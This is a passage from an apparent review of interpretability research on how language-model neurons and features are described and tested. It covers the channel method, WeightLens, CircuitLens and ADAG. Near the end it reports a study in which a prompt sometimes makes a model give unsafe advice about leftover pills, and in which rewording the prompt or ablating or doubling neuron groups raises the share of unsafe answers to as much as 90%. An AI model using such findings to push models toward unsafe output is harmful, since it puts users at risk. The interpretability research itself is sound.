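Removing the matched channel was bound to lower the gate's weighted sum, because that channel is by definition the one that fits the input best. The gate's nonlinearity then makes the drop look more complete, since a small or negative sum gives an activation close to zero. It is more surprising that other channels made so little difference, because several of them could have jointly driven the gate on each input.

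The experiment changes the neuron's weights but not its inputs, so it doesn't show which head or earlier neuron supplied the signal. The two splits could be combined by taking the dot product of a head's output with a single channel. This would measure how much the head contributes through that channel, and might show, for example, that one head drives a neuron only through the neuron's channel for the word "until". Avrahamy and colleagues suggest using channels to trace circuits but have not yet tried it.

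In one layer 18 neuron of Gemma 2 2B, different channels open the gate in different contexts. On phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", an "until" channel opens it while the neuron's other weighted sum is −2.25, giving an activation of −4.53. In program code with comparison operators, a "negative" channel opens it while the other sum is 1.76, giving an activation of 2.76. The neuron's effect on later layers therefore has opposite signs in the two cases. Splitting only the gate's sum would explain why the neuron fires but not the sign of its effect.

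### Predicting where a neuron fires

Avrahamy and colleagues also made predictions about new texts. They had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and some activating passages. From the description, a language model wrote 40 texts that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. A channel passed if the neuron's average activation was significantly higher on the first set. For comparison, they described each neuron by the sparse autoencoder features that best matched its read vector:

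| Share of channels that passed | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary channels | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Best autoencoder baseline | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

The channels did better than the alternatives in every layer, but in Gemma more than half of the channels failed. Passing means only that the neuron was more active on average, which is much weaker than predicting whether it will fire on a given text. The random baseline of around 20% is higher than a 5% significance threshold would suggest, perhaps because texts about a specific topic activate many neurons more than neutral texts do.

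The researchers also checked how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. They showed a language model a text that strongly activated the neuron, along with the description of the matched channel and four descriptions from other neurons. The model picked the matched channel's description 49% to 60% of the time, where chance would be 20%. Channels can only capture what aligns with the vocabulary, so the method doesn't cover neurons that respond to position or work through the normalisation scale.

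*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test of predictions from weights, on transcoder features instead of neurons. Its method, WeightLens, looks for tokens that are unusually strongly connected to a feature, either through the embeddings or through earlier features. It then runs each token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

After this check, 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small still had at least one token, compared with 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. For the rest, the weights alone did not identify any token that reliably activated the feature. The share was lowest in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, probably because features there depend on the surrounding text. A large virtual weight from a token is therefore a reason to test the token, but in the two newer models the token often does not reliably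 activate the feature.

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used contributions from actual texts. Their second method, CircuitLens, splits a feature's input by head and source position, finds the pairs with unusually large contributions and hides all the other words. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to fire on things with no clear theme. With only the contributing words visible, it was much clearer that the feature fired on things already mentioned in the text, or on things that came with words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

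They also grouped each feature's activating texts by which heads and earlier features contributed. In layer 7 of the same model, the average feature had 4.5 groups, compared with about 1 in layer 0. Like the "number" neuron in GPT-2 Large, many features can become active through several routes.

The researchers scored each description by having a language model write texts to match it, then checking whether the feature was active on those texts and inactive on unrelated ones. Descriptions based on contributions were rarely as unclear as the worst ones based on activations alone. Contributions helped to explain why a feature had fired, but the researchers still needed a wide range of example texts to predict when it would fire again. The best results came from a collection of 2.3 billion tokens, about a hundred times larger than the smaller one they tried.

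### Describing neurons by their inputs

Automatic descriptions of neurons usually rely on the words at which a neuron fires. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that these are often the wrong words to look at. Their system uses the replacement model from their earlier circuit work to divide a neuron's activation among all the input tokens, then describes the neuron based on each token's share. It also describes the neuron based on its contributions to the scores of possible next words.

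One test measured how far back in the text the tokens that activate a neuron are, using 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the passages on which each was most active. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, tokens further back accounted for a growing share. Someone reading only a few words around the point where a later-layer neuron fires would often miss what activated it.

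ADAG groups neurons that have similar inputs and similar effects. A language model then writes a description of each group, and another model tries to predict from the description which tokens will get credit. The correlation between predicted and actual credit is the description's score. On eight groups from the circuit that completes the Dallas question with "Austin", the average scores were:

| Description of | Written by a human expert | Written by a language model |
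|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group does to the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The language model had an advantage, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts. More importantly, the score measures how well a description matches the computed credit on the same texts the describer saw. An accurate description would score highly even if the method had credited the wrong words. The scores show that the credit follows describable patterns, but they don't test whether the credited words drive the neurons.

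Arora and colleagues also experimented on the groups, always measuring the model's output. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which fits the label.

A more demanding case came from a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give unsafe advice about leftover pills. An earlier study had rewritten the prompt in more than 150 ways, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups. For each group, the researchers compared its contribution to the output on each version with how often that version led to unsafe answers. They then set the group's activations to zero, or doubled them, on the original prompt, where 28% of the answers were unsafe without any change:

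| Group's label | Correlation with unsafe answers | Unsafe at zero | Unsafe when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The two groups with the strongest correlations behaved as expected. One responds to the word "pills" and makes the model more careful, and the other responds to "ridiculous" and makes it less so. In the other three groups, setting the activations to zero had the opposite effect from what the correlation suggests. The "medication safety deflection" group contributed more on versions that led to safe answers, yet removing it eliminated unsafe answers. Arora and colleagues think that the "urgent medication reminders" group is mostly needed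 for following instructions in general. If so, the reason that removing it would stop the model from giving the advice is unrelated to safety.

The same rewritten prompts could also provide the missing test on the neurons. ADAG attributes one group's activation to the word "ridiculous". Comparing the group's activations on versions of the prompt with and without that word would show whether the word drives those neurons or whether something else in the prompt would have activated them anyway.
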